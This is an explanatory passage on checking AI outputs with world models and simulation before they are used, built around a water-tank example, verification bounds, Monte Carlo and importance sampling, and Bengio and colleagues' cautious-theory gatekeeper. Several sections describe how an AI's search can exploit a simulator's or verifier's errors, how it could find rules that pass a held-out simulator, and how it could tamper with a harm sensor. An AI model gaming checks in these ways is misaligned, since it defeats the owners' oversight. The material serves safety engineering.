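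When logs aren't enough, engineers have to carry out the actions and compare the results with the predictions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) recommends testing on kinds of intervention absent from training, including new objects and delayed effects. It forecasts that purely predictive models will handle familiar changes of action but get much worse on the new kinds, though future experiments still have to check this.

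Even a perfect experiment may not show which individual outcomes an AI changed. Suppose 10 of 100 tanks overflow under the old float valve, and 10 of 100 overflow under the AI's rule. The same ten tanks might have flooded either way, or the AI's rule might have saved ten tanks and flooded ten others. Each episode happens only once, under one rule, so the data can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves this in general, for any amount of data and any size of model.

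The result matters for writing specifications. An experiment can check "The rule must not make floods more frequent than the float valve did" by measuring the two frequencies, but data alone can't settle "The rule must not flood anyone who would otherwise have stayed dry", because it concerns individual cases.

Physical assumptions can sometimes allow a model to estimate what would have happened under a different action. If a boat's engine and a hidden current push it as separate forces for a short time, the current's effect is nearly the same whichever way the boat was heading. To estimate where another heading would have taken the boat, the model can therefore start from where the boat ended up and add the predicted difference between the two headings. In four simulated environments, this method raised the share of variation that the models explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. It fails when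 the hidden factor, such as a worn motor, changes how strongly an action works.

### Why accurate predictions can still produce bad plans

A model's average error combines mistakes that matter for a decision with mistakes that don't. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, separated the two in a small grid world where an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers describing the world affected the task. The other six described things the agent could ignore, such as a wandering object. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the agent succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other. Most of the worse model's errors were in the six numbers that affected the task.

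Across 55 models, success was strongly related to error in the relevant numbers (a rank correlation of −0.84) but only weakly related to total error (−0.25). The researchers knew which numbers were relevant because they had built the world. Estimating relevance from a learned model instead didn't work well. Relevance also depends on the task, so a model that is good enough for one decision may be poor for another.

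Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced a published world model on a two-room navigation task. Of three trained versions, the most accurate did best at reaching nearby goals. For distant goals, the least accurate version did best by a wide margin, and the other two ended up farther from the goal than an agent moving at random. This is one toy task with one training run per version, and the versions also differed in other ways, such as how many past frames they received. Still, it shows that lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better long-range plans.

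An AI that plans with a model also tends to pick plans whose risk the model underestimates, much as a search tends to pick rules that fool the moisture sensor. For example, 100 pumping rules might each cause 10 overflows in 10,000 episodes, while the model's estimates for them range from 5 to 15 and average 10. An AI that picks the rule with the lowest estimate will choose one estimated at 5, half the true number. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that showing a model is calibrated across all plans doesn't show that it is calibrated for the plans a system selects.

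The model's errors tend to be largest where it had little data, and *SAFER* (2026) describes how optimisers for self-driving cars select such regions. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. A rarely used shortcut looks fast and safe in the robot's model, which contains no forklifts because none passed during training.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a planner can vary its behaviour continuously, for example by adjusting the probability of each action, then any model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking of plans ranks some worse plan above a better one. The only exception is a useless model that rates all plans the same. A useful model therefore can't treat some better and worse plans as equally good without also putting others in the wrong order. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and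 actions.

The theorem is less alarming for a gatekeeper than it sounds, because a gatekeeper only has to reject plans that exceed the risk limit, not rank plans correctly. A model that overstates every risk by varying amounts will get many rankings wrong but never let a dangerous plan through. The gatekeeper can then fail only by rejecting good plans, which is a reason to prefer sound models to models that are accurate on average.

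### How errors add up over time

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of model errors on a guarantee. Suppose someone has proved that a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, is safe in the model for n steps. Suppose also that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most e. In the real world, the policy is then safe with probability at least

(1 − e)^n,

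because the proof applies throughout if the model is right at every step. With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this comes to 37%. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has turned a perfect proof into a rather poor assurance. To reach 99% over the same 1,000 steps, e would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

The formula treats e as the chance of an error at a step when no earlier step has had one. If the owner knows only the overall error rate at each step, every run might contain exactly one error. The guaranteed minimum chance of an error-free run is then 1 − n × e, which here is zero.

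However, many errors are harmless, so the true probability of safety can be much higher than the formula's minimum. If the tank's true p is 0.30 instead of 0.25, then in 5% of steps the water rises where the model would have it fall. Over a typical episode of four steps, the formula gives a minimum of 0.95^4, or about 81%, but the tank actually stays safe in 99.9% of episodes. The minimum is correct but far too loose for an owner who needs 99.98%.

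*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contains a related formula for how far ahead it is safe to plan. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real world give to any event in the next step. Let ε be the largest reversal that the owner will tolerate when comparing two plans, measured in units of the most reward that one step can bring. No reversal exceeds ε as long as the planner looks ahead at most

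H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)^2 + 4ε/δ)] / 2

steps. (Strictly, H limits the effective horizon of a planner that gives later steps less weight.) With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11. With δ = 0.0001, it is 101. Making the model a hundred times as accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold, and the result is tight, so a cleverer proof can't improve on it without further assumptions.

### The objection that the world is too complex

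Dickson thinks these difficulties are fatal for the threats that matter most. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A proof applies to symbols and rules, and it reaches the physical world only through a model.
2. A strong guarantee against some harm therefore needs a precise model of everything that could lead to it.
3. The most serious AI threats involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.
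4. Even perfect equations need measurements to start from. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
5. AI won't remove these obstacles in time, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on them, and AI at the level of a human expert would only add more of the same.

Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against most of the important threats won't arrive soon. The best evidence is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers formally verified software for it, but the proof covered only bugs in the program. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA sequences harmless would require something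 like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The first premise is true, and supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept it. The last premise looks weaker than it did in 2024. Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and it has gone well beyond that. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs, and a theorem prover can't supply missing measurements of the human body.

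The second premise is too strong, because a model can be crude as long as it errs on the safe side. Engineers don't simulate the atoms in a bridge, for example. A comment on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay makes a similar point about DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but not a simulation of the human body. The guarantee doesn't cover new pathogens that aren't on the list. A crude model that covered those too would have to treat every unfamiliar sequence as dangerous, which would make the machine of little use to researchers.

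Omohundro's answer is to design systems so that people can verify them. A LessWrong commenter objected that this works for proving that a system is safe from attack, but not for proving that a program is safe for other systems. A programmer might prove that a server resists every attack of a specified kind, whoever the attacker is, because the proof needs a model only of the server. Proving that a program will never damage any server elsewhere needs a model of all those servers, including their undiscovered bugs. Omohundro agreed that the aim was to protect infrastructure against AI. Complexity is therefore a much smaller problem for defending a known system than for showing that an AI's output is harmless to everything else.

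Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection and offered three replies. One is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, for instance by covering several theories at once, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This works for uncertainty the engineer can express. If the tank's owner knows only that p lies between 0.20 and 0.30, the verifier can use the worst value, find 9.3 overflows in 10,000, and reject the rule. But an owner who never thought of a sticky valve won't include one in the model. And if the uncertainty is large, a guarantee that accounts for it may be too weak to justify using anything.

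Another reply is that dangerous plans also need a predictable world. In many scenarios where people lose control of AI, the AI reliably carries out a long, complicated plan. According to this reply, if the world is predictable enough for that, it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate model. This is the weakest of the replies. The AI might have such a model when the verifier doesn't. Causing harm is also easier than ruling it out, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while the verifier has to cover every way an output could go wrong. Someone can break a window with a brick without predicting where the glass will land. Accidents, such as a chatbot recommending the wrong dose, can also happen without any plan.

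Their remaining reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is correct, and explicit assumptions are useful, because an owner who sees "p = 0.25" knows what to measure. But some assumptions are much easier to check than others. Suppose the owner fits an overflow pipe that can carry 20 litres a minute to a drain, and the inlet can deliver at most 5. As long as the pipe stays clear, the floor stays dry whatever the value of p and whatever pumping rule the AI proposes. This argument also uses a world model, but it is so small that the owner can check both numbers in an afternoon. Nobody has found a comparable arrangement for a chatbot's advice, so the verifier would need the kind of detailed model of people that Dickson considers out of reach.

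## Estimating an output's effects by simulation

Even if the tank's owner has measured p carefully and accepts the model, the owner still has to find out how often the AI's pumping rule makes the modelled tank overflow. A formula gives the answer for the tank. For systems without such a formula, engineers usually estimate the answer by simulating the system under random conditions, a method called Monte Carlo estimation.

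### The procedure

1. Fix the output. The owner freezes the pumping rule before the first run, because a rule that the AI adjusts after seeing the results may suit only those results.
2. Sample the conditions. The computer draws at random whatever the output doesn't control. In the tank, this is whether the water rises or falls at each step. For a self-driving car, it would include the weather and the other traffic.
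3. Run the model until the episode ends.
4. Count the runs that end in harm, as the safety specification defines it.
5. Compute an interval for the true probability of harm, since the count depends partly on luck.
6. Compare the upper end of the interval with the limit, and accept the output only if it is lower.

In step 3, the owner would miss 72% of the overflows by stopping every run after ten steps to save time. Ten steps might seem enough because an episode lasts about four on average, but the water needs at least eight steps to climb from level 2 to level 10, and it usually takes longer. Even a tank with p = 0.30, which overflows in 9.3 of 10,000 episodes, would appear to overflow in only 1.8 and would pass.

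### How many runs are enough

In 10,000 complete runs of the tank, the owner should expect about 1.35 overflows, and there is a 26% chance of seeing none, so a run of clean results doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the true probability of harm per run is q, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−nq). This drops to 5% when nq is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on q after n clean runs is about 3/n.

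This "rule of three" is useful for checking safety claims. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One could conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles, but by the same arithmetic, that conclusion has only 63% confidence. For 95% confidence, the car would need to cover about three million miles, also without an intervention, on the same kinds of road and among drivers who behave the same way.

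To show that the tank's risk is below 1 in 5,000, the owner needs about 15,000 clean runs. The AI's rule really does meet the limit, but it would produce 15,000 clean runs only about 13% of the time. The owner can do better by planning more runs from the start and allowing some overflows:

| Runs | Overflows expected | Most overflows allowed | Chance that the AI's rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 2.0 | 0 | 13% |
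| 100,000 | 13.5 | 12 | 40% |
| 300,000 | 40.6 | 47 | 86% |

So many runs are necessary because the rule's risk is fairly close to the limit. A rule that overflowed once in a million episodes would pass the 15,000-run test 98.5% of the time. Even very high confidence is practical for a rule that safe, because raising it from 95% to 99.9999% increases the number of clean runs required only from 15,000 to about 69,000.

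A computer can simulate 300,000 tank episodes in seconds. But if one run of a power-grid model takes a minute, 300,000 runs take 208 days on a single computer.

The 95% also applies only to one test of one rule. Suppose an AI submits 20 rules, each slightly over the limit. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The owner can compensate by dividing the 5% among the 20 tests, which raises the requirement to about 30,000 clean runs per rule. To do this, the owner needs to know how many rules the AI has tried.

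### Finding rare harms with fewer runs

Importance sampling makes harm common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. In an altered tank simulation, the water rises with probability 0.75 and falls with probability 0.25, the reverse of the original model. About 89% of runs now overflow. Each rise is three times as likely as in the original model and each fall a third as likely. Every run that overflows has exactly eight more rises than falls, so it is 3^8 = 6,561 times as likely as it should be. The owner therefore counts it as 1/6,561 of an overflow:

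0.889/6,561 = 1.35 in 10,000.

With 1,000 runs, the 95% interval goes from about 1.33 to 1.38 in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 59 million runs to be as precise.

The method works this well because the engineer knew how the tank overflows. Suppose the floor can also flood because the pump runs dry and bursts its seal, which happens in 1 of 1,000 runs where the water reaches the target level. The true frequency of floods is then about 11.4 in 10,000. But only 11% of the altered runs reach the target, so there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 of them include no burst seal. The owner would then get the same estimate of 1.35 in 10,000, with the same narrow interval, and install a rule that causes floods more than five times as often as the limit allows. In the other 10% of cases, a single burst seal would raise the estimate to about 91 in 10,000. The method is right on average over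 many such experiments, but the owner does only one. Adding 10,000 ordinary runs would guard against this, because about ten of them would include a burst seal.

Splitting keeps the probabilities unchanged and divides the route to disaster into stages. The owner does 10,000 runs from level 2, of which about 1 in 91 reach level 6 before the target, then another 10,000 from level 6, of which about 1 in 81 overflow. Multiplying the two fractions gives about 1 in 7,381. In each stage, more than 100 runs reach the next level or overflow, whereas 20,000 ordinary runs would include only two or three overflows. The engineer has to know which intermediate states lead towards harm, which is obvious for rising water but much less so for an AI's business plan.

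Testing safeguards separately can also reduce the number of runs needed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n^2 cases. Showing that an alarm fails less than once in 100 cases takes about 300 runs without a failure, so two alarms need about 600. Testing the pair directly against a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. But the failures must be independent. Two alarms on the same fuse can fail together, and so did the models in Cao and Bansal's experiment, which had all learned from the same data.

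Randomising the conditions also saves runs. Suppose ten features of the tank's surroundings, such as rainfall and mains pressure, can each take five values. That gives nearly ten million combinations, too many to test one by one. If the computer draws a random combination for each run, 15,000 clean runs still support a limit of 1 in 5,000. However, the limit then applies to the average over all the combinations, weighted in the proportions the engineer chose. A rule that floods the room in every thunderstorm would still meet the limit if thunderstorms made up 1 in 10,000 of the sampled episodes.

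The owner can also randomise p. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.30, the average risk is about 2.4 overflows in 10,000 episodes, and the rule fails. A more cautious owner would look at the risk at the worst plausible value of p instead of the average risk.

Adversarial search looks for failures directly instead of sampling at random, for instance by changing the conditions a little at a time and keeping the changes that bring the water closest to the top. It can find a failure in a few hundred runs that random sampling would miss in a million. In the tank, it would quickly find that eight rises in a row cause an overflow. That sequence has a probability of 0.25^8, or 1 in 65,536, so the true risk is at least that high. By adding up the probabilities of more such sequences, the owner could prove that a bad rule breaks the limit. But a search that finds nothing doesn't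 put an upper bound on the risk, because it may have missed some failures.

The difference matters on the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use for verifiers. Randomised tests are at level 3 and automated searches for failures at levels 4 and 5. A level 6 method would cover every possible input if it ran for ever. Level 8, the lowest they accept, requires a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Random runs with a proper confidence interval arguably reach level 8, because the interval limits how much risk the runs could have missed.

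### Judging an output by its expected loss

The owner could compare costs and benefits instead of setting a limit on overflows. Suppose an overflow causes £2 million of damage and the AI's rule saves £400 per episode compared with the present system. The expected loss is £2,000,000/7,381, or about £271 per episode, so the rule is worth installing. The rule would break even at 1 overflow in 5,000 episodes, which could be how the owner arrived at the limit.

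If p is really 0.30, the expected loss is about £1,860 per episode and the rule should fail. More runs with p = 0.25 would only make the owner more certain of the £271 estimate.

The estimate can also be very rough when harm is rare and expensive. With 10,000 runs, each overflow adds £200 to the estimated loss per episode. The owner has a 26% chance of seeing no overflows and estimating a loss of £0, and about a 16% chance of seeing three or more and rejecting a good rule.

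Expected loss works best for losses that are small enough to absorb and frequent enough to average out, and it works badly for someone whom a loss could ruin. Suppose the owner has no savings or insurance. The rule must run for 5,000 episodes without an overflow to save up the £2 million that a flood would cost. The owner gains £129 per episode on average, but there is a 49% chance that a flood will bankrupt them before then.

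An average can also obscure how bad the worst outcome is. A plan for operating a dam with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing £2.71 billion of damage has an expected loss of £271, the same as the pumping rule. Most people would think the dam plan needs much stricter scrutiny, especially if the dam's operator gets the savings and a town downstream suffers the damage. Simulation would also probably miss the risk, because 300,000 ordinary runs of the dam plan have a 97% chance of including no disaster, which would make the estimated loss £0.

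One solution is to set a separate limit for each size of harm, as in the societal risk curves that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. For example, the limits might be a 1 in 5,000 chance of damage above £1 million and a 1 in a billion chance of damage above £1 billion. The pumping rule would pass and the dam plan would fail. The verifier would then have to use importance sampling or splitting for the largest harms, since ordinary runs can't show that a risk is below one in a billion.

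### Why the best-scoring output looks too good

So far, the owner has tested a single rule, but an AI can also use a simulator to compare thousands of candidates and propose the one with the highest score. As the example of 100 equally risky pumping rules showed, that score is likely to be too high, and the error grows as the AI compares more candidates.

Suppose 1,000 plans are all worthless, and a simulator estimates the value of each with a random error whose standard deviation is £100. The average estimate is about £0, but the highest is about £324. With a million such plans, the highest is about £490. Decision analysts call this overestimation of the top-scoring option the optimiser's curse.

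The search still helps if some plans really are better than others. If the plans' true values vary with a standard deviation of £50, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans will score about £362 and be worth about £72. That is better than a random plan, but the score is about five times the plan's true value.

If the errors come from having too few runs, the owner can easily correct them by testing the winning plan again with fresh random numbers. The worthless plan's average score then drops back to £0. But if a fault in the simulator inflates this plan's score, the second test will repeat the error.

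Filtering out poor plans first doesn't solve the problem either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends its theorem about wrongly ranked plans to sets that contain only nearly optimal plans.

### Planners that searched for too long

In the clearest experiment on this, *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners on world models that other researchers had trained and released. In one task, an agent must move through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. The planner tries 300 action sequences in the world model, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, generates 300 new sequences resembling them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After each round, Tian and colleagues ran the plan in an accurate simulator of the task to see whether it worked.

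On 148 problems, the planner's success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the world model's predictions kept improving. The planner had found a working plan for 122 of the problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. In all 61 cases where the researchers could compare a working plan with the failed plan that replaced it, the world model had rated the failed plan higher.

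The fault came from the training data. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the position labels recorded a movement of one unit. The model learned from both and predicted about half the true movement. The usual test, which measures error on held-out data, missed the problem because that error was normal. The planner chose actions that were too large because the model predicted that they would end at the goal.

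After 10 rounds of search, 85% of a difference the world model predicted between two plans showed up when the researchers carried them out. After 20 rounds, only 44% did, and the planner was choosing plans mainly on the basis of the model's errors.

This happened on more than one task. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

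Tian and colleagues tried several standard measures of whether a predicted outcome looks unusual. On the two-room task, these measures were barely better than chance at separating failed plans from working ones. Both kinds of plan came from a search for a prediction that looked like success.

They then compared several remedies on the two-room task:

| Remedy | Success rate of the final plan |
|---|---|
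| None | 39% |
| Try three times as many plans per round | 45% |
| Keep actions within the range seen in training | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise plans on which five models disagree | 61% |
| Check that the predicted movement matches the planned actions | 76% |
| Correct the labels and retrain the model | 82% |

The 76% came from the researchers' own method, the "round-trip check". A small neural network estimates what actions would normally connect two successive predicted states. If the estimate differs from the planned actions, the planner lowers the plan's score. In the two-room task, the model predicted a short movement for a large action, so the network's estimate didn't match the planned action. The check adds at most 3.1% to planning time and doesn't require anyone to know what is wrong with the model. But it can't detect errors that leave actions and movements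 consistent, and it can lower the success rate on tasks where the planner was already reliable, in one case from 67% to 52%.

An agent that can look around and plan again has an alternative to the check. With short searches and a second attempt, the ordinary planner solved 88% of the two-room problems, almost the same share as with the check. Replanning doesn't help with an output that people can't undo, such as a released chemical.

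### Policies trained inside a simulator

An AI can exploit a world model more thoroughly by training in it. In such training, a robot's policy practises in videos that the model generates, and a reward changes the policy after each attempt. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that this is harder than using the model to produce a fixed set of training examples, because the changing policy reaches new situations, where a simulator that stays the same fails most often.

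In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies for robot arms in a video model and tested them on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks that stood in for reality. They found that success in the generated videos could keep rising while success on the benchmark lagged behind. In one of their examples, the video shows the robot grasping an object, but the real robot misses when it makes the same movements.

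The researchers used two main remedies. They started some practice runs just before the point where the policy usually failed, so that the world model had less time to accumulate errors. Partway through training, they also recorded the changed policy performing the actual tasks and retrained the world model on those recordings.

The second remedy made the bigger difference. On two groups of tasks, a world model trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy led to 75.8% success. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the original policy raised this only to 77.5%, but adding 1,000 recordings of the changed policy raised it to 82.5%. Without the late starting points, success was 79.7%. Across all four groups of tasks, the full method raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. On a physical Franka robot arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%.

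In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the world model fixed and instead reduced the reward for videos that seemed unreliable. A second network estimates how unreliable each video is, from 0 to 1, and the training program multiplies the reward by 1 minus some fraction of that estimate. The average success rate on three groups of LIBERO tasks was 63.7%, compared with 48.7% before training and 60.9% for a version of Jiang and colleagues' method without the retraining step. On a real robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best penalty size also varied between task groups, so engineers would have to find it by experiment.

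Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, trained an agent to find a simulator's errors before a policy could exploit them. The agent's reward is the simulator's prediction error, so it seeks out the situations the simulator predicts worst. The simulator learns from those situations, and the agent then looks for new ones. They also proved that the simulator's error in estimating any policy's value is at most a constant times the largest reward such an agent can collect, provided that small changes in the situation have only small effects on a policy's predicted value.

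The researchers trained new policies only in the finished simulator, then tested them on the original task without further training. When the simulator was built in the ordinary way, from data that a reward-seeking agent collected, the policies failed on three of four control tasks. When the error-seeking agent collected the data, the policies came close to the best possible performance on all four, averaged over five runs.

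In a separate test on a pendulum, the method increased the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the most sensitive situations from 0.178 to 0.081. This is usually a good tradeoff for safety. However, the error-seeking agent has to try things out in the real system, which is acceptable with a pendulum or a small tank but not with a dam above a town.

### Keeping the test separate from the search

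Simulators predict real performance more accurately for policies that weren't trained in them. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared success rates in a learned simulator with those of real robots, using 50 simulated and 20 real trials per policy, and found a correlation of 0.88. *PiL-World* (2026) found a correlation of 0.94. It also reduced the average gap between simulated and real success rates from 63 percentage points with an earlier simulator to 12.

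These results are good enough for choosing between two robots, but a gap of 12 points is 600 times the tank's limit of 0.02%. The real trials also can't show that the simulators predict rare failures correctly, because a robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could still fail 14% of the time.

A gatekeeper should therefore avoid scoring an output in the same simulator that the AI used to find it. In their review of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues likewise say that a simulator's value as evidence depends on whether it is independent of the system under test and covers the conditions of actual use. For the tank, the AI could search for a rule in one model, and the owner could test the winning rule in a second model that a different engineer built from different measurements. A rule that does well only because of a mistake in the first model would probably fail in the second.

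The second simulator loses some of its independence each time the owner uses it. If the AI can submit as many rules as it likes and learns which ones passed, it can search for rules that pass, and it will eventually find one that exploits the second simulator's errors too. The owner can slow this down by limiting submissions, keeping the detailed results private and replacing the simulator from time to time.

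## Allowing for doubt about which world model is true

The AI's pumping rule meets the owner's limit if p is 0.25 and breaks it if p is 0.30, but simulating both cases doesn't show how seriously to take the second. The owner could reject every rule that fails under some value of p, but almost any rule fails if p is high enough. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (August 2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose, as a compromise, judging an action by an alarming theory of the world that is still plausible given the data.

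### From data to a posterior

A theory here is a complete world model, such as "the water rises with probability 0.25". Each theory has a prior, its probability before anyone looks at the data. To get each theory's posterior, the owner multiplies its prior by the probability of the observed data under that theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the owner considers only p = 0.25 and p = 0.30, gives each a prior of 50%, and sees the water rise in 25 of 100 steps. That result is 1.85 times as likely under p = 0.25 as under p = 0.30, so the posteriors are 65% and 35%. After 1,000 steps with 250 rises, they are 99.8% and 0.2%.

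Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions may let the majority outvote that member. Listening only to the most pessimistic member would be safe, but one member with unfounded fears could then block every action. Their rule therefore considers both how pessimistic a theory is and how well it fits the data.

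### The cautious theory

Suppose the AI proposes flushing the tank's inlet pipe at high pressure. This could burst the pipe, and the owner will accept at most a 0.05 probability of that.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe is sound | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| The pipe is worn | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| The pipe is cracked | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

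The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is the sum of the products, about 0.041. A gatekeeper that uses this average would allow the flush. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product, in this case the theory that the pipe is cracked. It predicts a probability of 0.4, so a gatekeeper that uses it would reject the flush.

The posterior only helps to select the cautious theory and doesn't reduce the 0.4, so the decision is less sensitive to the owner's priors, which may be little more than guesses. With a posterior of 0.125 for a crack instead of 0.1, the average would be just over the limit and the averaging gatekeeper would change its decision. The cautious theory stays the same for any posterior above about 1 in 600. Below that, the crack is no longer considered and the flush goes ahead.

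If the posteriors are right, about 96 of every 100 flushes rejected out of caution in this situation would have done no harm.

### The bound for independent data

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough independent observations, the cautious theory's prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. "Independent" means every observation comes from the same distribution, whatever happened before.

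The proof starts from the fact that, with enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. After that, any other theory whose product of posterior and predicted harm is larger than the true theory's must also predict more harm.

In the tank example, if the level rises in exactly a quarter of the steps, the cautious theory is p = 0.30 for about the first 310 steps, so the owner rejects the pumping rule. After that, the cautious theory is p = 0.25, and the owner accepts the rule.

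The theorem gives no figure for "enough". If p is really 0.30, there is about a 3% chance that the first 400 steps will contain so few rises that the cautious theory is p = 0.25. The owner would then install a rule that breaks the limit. The theorem guarantees that such mistakes eventually stop, but the owner can't tell whether they have stopped yet.

### The bound for dependent data

An AI that acts on the world influences the data it collects, so its observations usually aren't independent. As a result, the true theory may never have the highest posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker result, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. For δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below a twentieth of the prior.

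They explain this with an imaginary stock whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. On average, this price never rises, so the chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, an investor could expect to profit by buying the stock and selling it if its price grew twentyfold.

This leads to a bound on harm. With probability at least 1 − δ,

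true probability of harm ≤ (largest product of posterior and predicted harm) / (δ × prior of the true theory).

The bound can be useless. If each theory about the pipe had a prior of 1/3, the bound would be 0.04/(0.05 × 1/3), or 2.4, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

The gatekeeper can get a better bound by using a shortlist of theories. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. The bound is the highest prediction of harm from any theory on the shortlist. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never too low, however many actions the gatekeeper checks.

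For the pipe, α = 0.016 meets the condition with δ = 0.05. The crack stays on the shortlist and the bound is 0.4. With α = 0.2, the crack drops off the shortlist, the bound falls to 0.002 and the flush goes ahead, but the theorem then guarantees the bound with a probability of less than 40%.

### If the true theory has no prior

All these bounds assume that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. This is the most important assumption, because data can't raise a prior of zero.

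Suppose the tank's inlet valve sticks near the top. If the owner gives this theory a prior of 20%, data from the lower levels won't reduce that probability, and the theory becomes the cautious one. The owner will then rightly reject the pumping rule. If the owner never thought of a sticky valve, the same calculation will lead them to approve the rule with great confidence.

The posterior may not converge if the true theory is not among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one that favours heads and another that favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses continue, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

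One way to make it more likely that the list contains the true theory is to include every theory that a computer program can express, with lower priors for longer programs. But this makes the shortlist bound very loose. If each extra bit of program halves the prior, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior of about 8 in 10^31, and α has to be smaller still. The shortlist could then include extremely far-fetched theories, some of which would predict disaster from almost any action, making useful actions harder to approve.

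The shortlist can help with faulty measurements, such as a moisture sensor that misses water on the far wall. The theories "harm means a wet floor" and "harm means a wet sensor" predict the same data while the sensor works, so such data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, both will probably stay on the shortlist. If tampering with the sensor also counts as harm under the first theory, the gatekeeper can reject an action that would tamper with it, even if nobody has done so before.

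### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and its average reward is the number of present features that are on a hidden list. Each pull adds random noise to the reward. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set near the average reward expected from the best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Arms with higher average rewards are therefore more dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety.

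There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, few enough to calculate every posterior exactly. The agent starts with all of them equally likely, learns from each reward, tends to choose arms it expects to pay well, and can pull up to 25 times. The researchers compared four gatekeepers over 10,000 episodes, with different limits on the probability of an explosion per pull:

| Gatekeeper | Deaths and reward |
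|---|---|
| Knows the true hidden list | Almost no deaths at strict limits, but many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Averages over the posterior | No deaths at strict limits. At looser ones, frequent deaths and generally less reward than with the true list |
| Uses the cautious theory | Few deaths and little reward |
| Uses the shortlist | With α near 0, few deaths and little reward, even at loose limits. With α near 1, frequent deaths |

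The gatekeeper that used the true world model still allowed many deaths because the limit applied to each pull separately. If every pull had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of full-length episodes would end in one. An owner who cares about the total risk needs a much stricter limit on each action.

Raising α increased reward up to a point, but at a limit of 0.1, raising it further made explosions come so early that reward fell. At intermediate values of α, the shortlist did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the opposite. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the new rules are better than averaging with a stricter limit.

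The researchers also checked the shortlist's estimates while an agent pulled arms at random, with no rejections and no deaths. The estimates were at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for arms with a 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually produced estimates that were too low. Most of the estimates that were high enough were for safer arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

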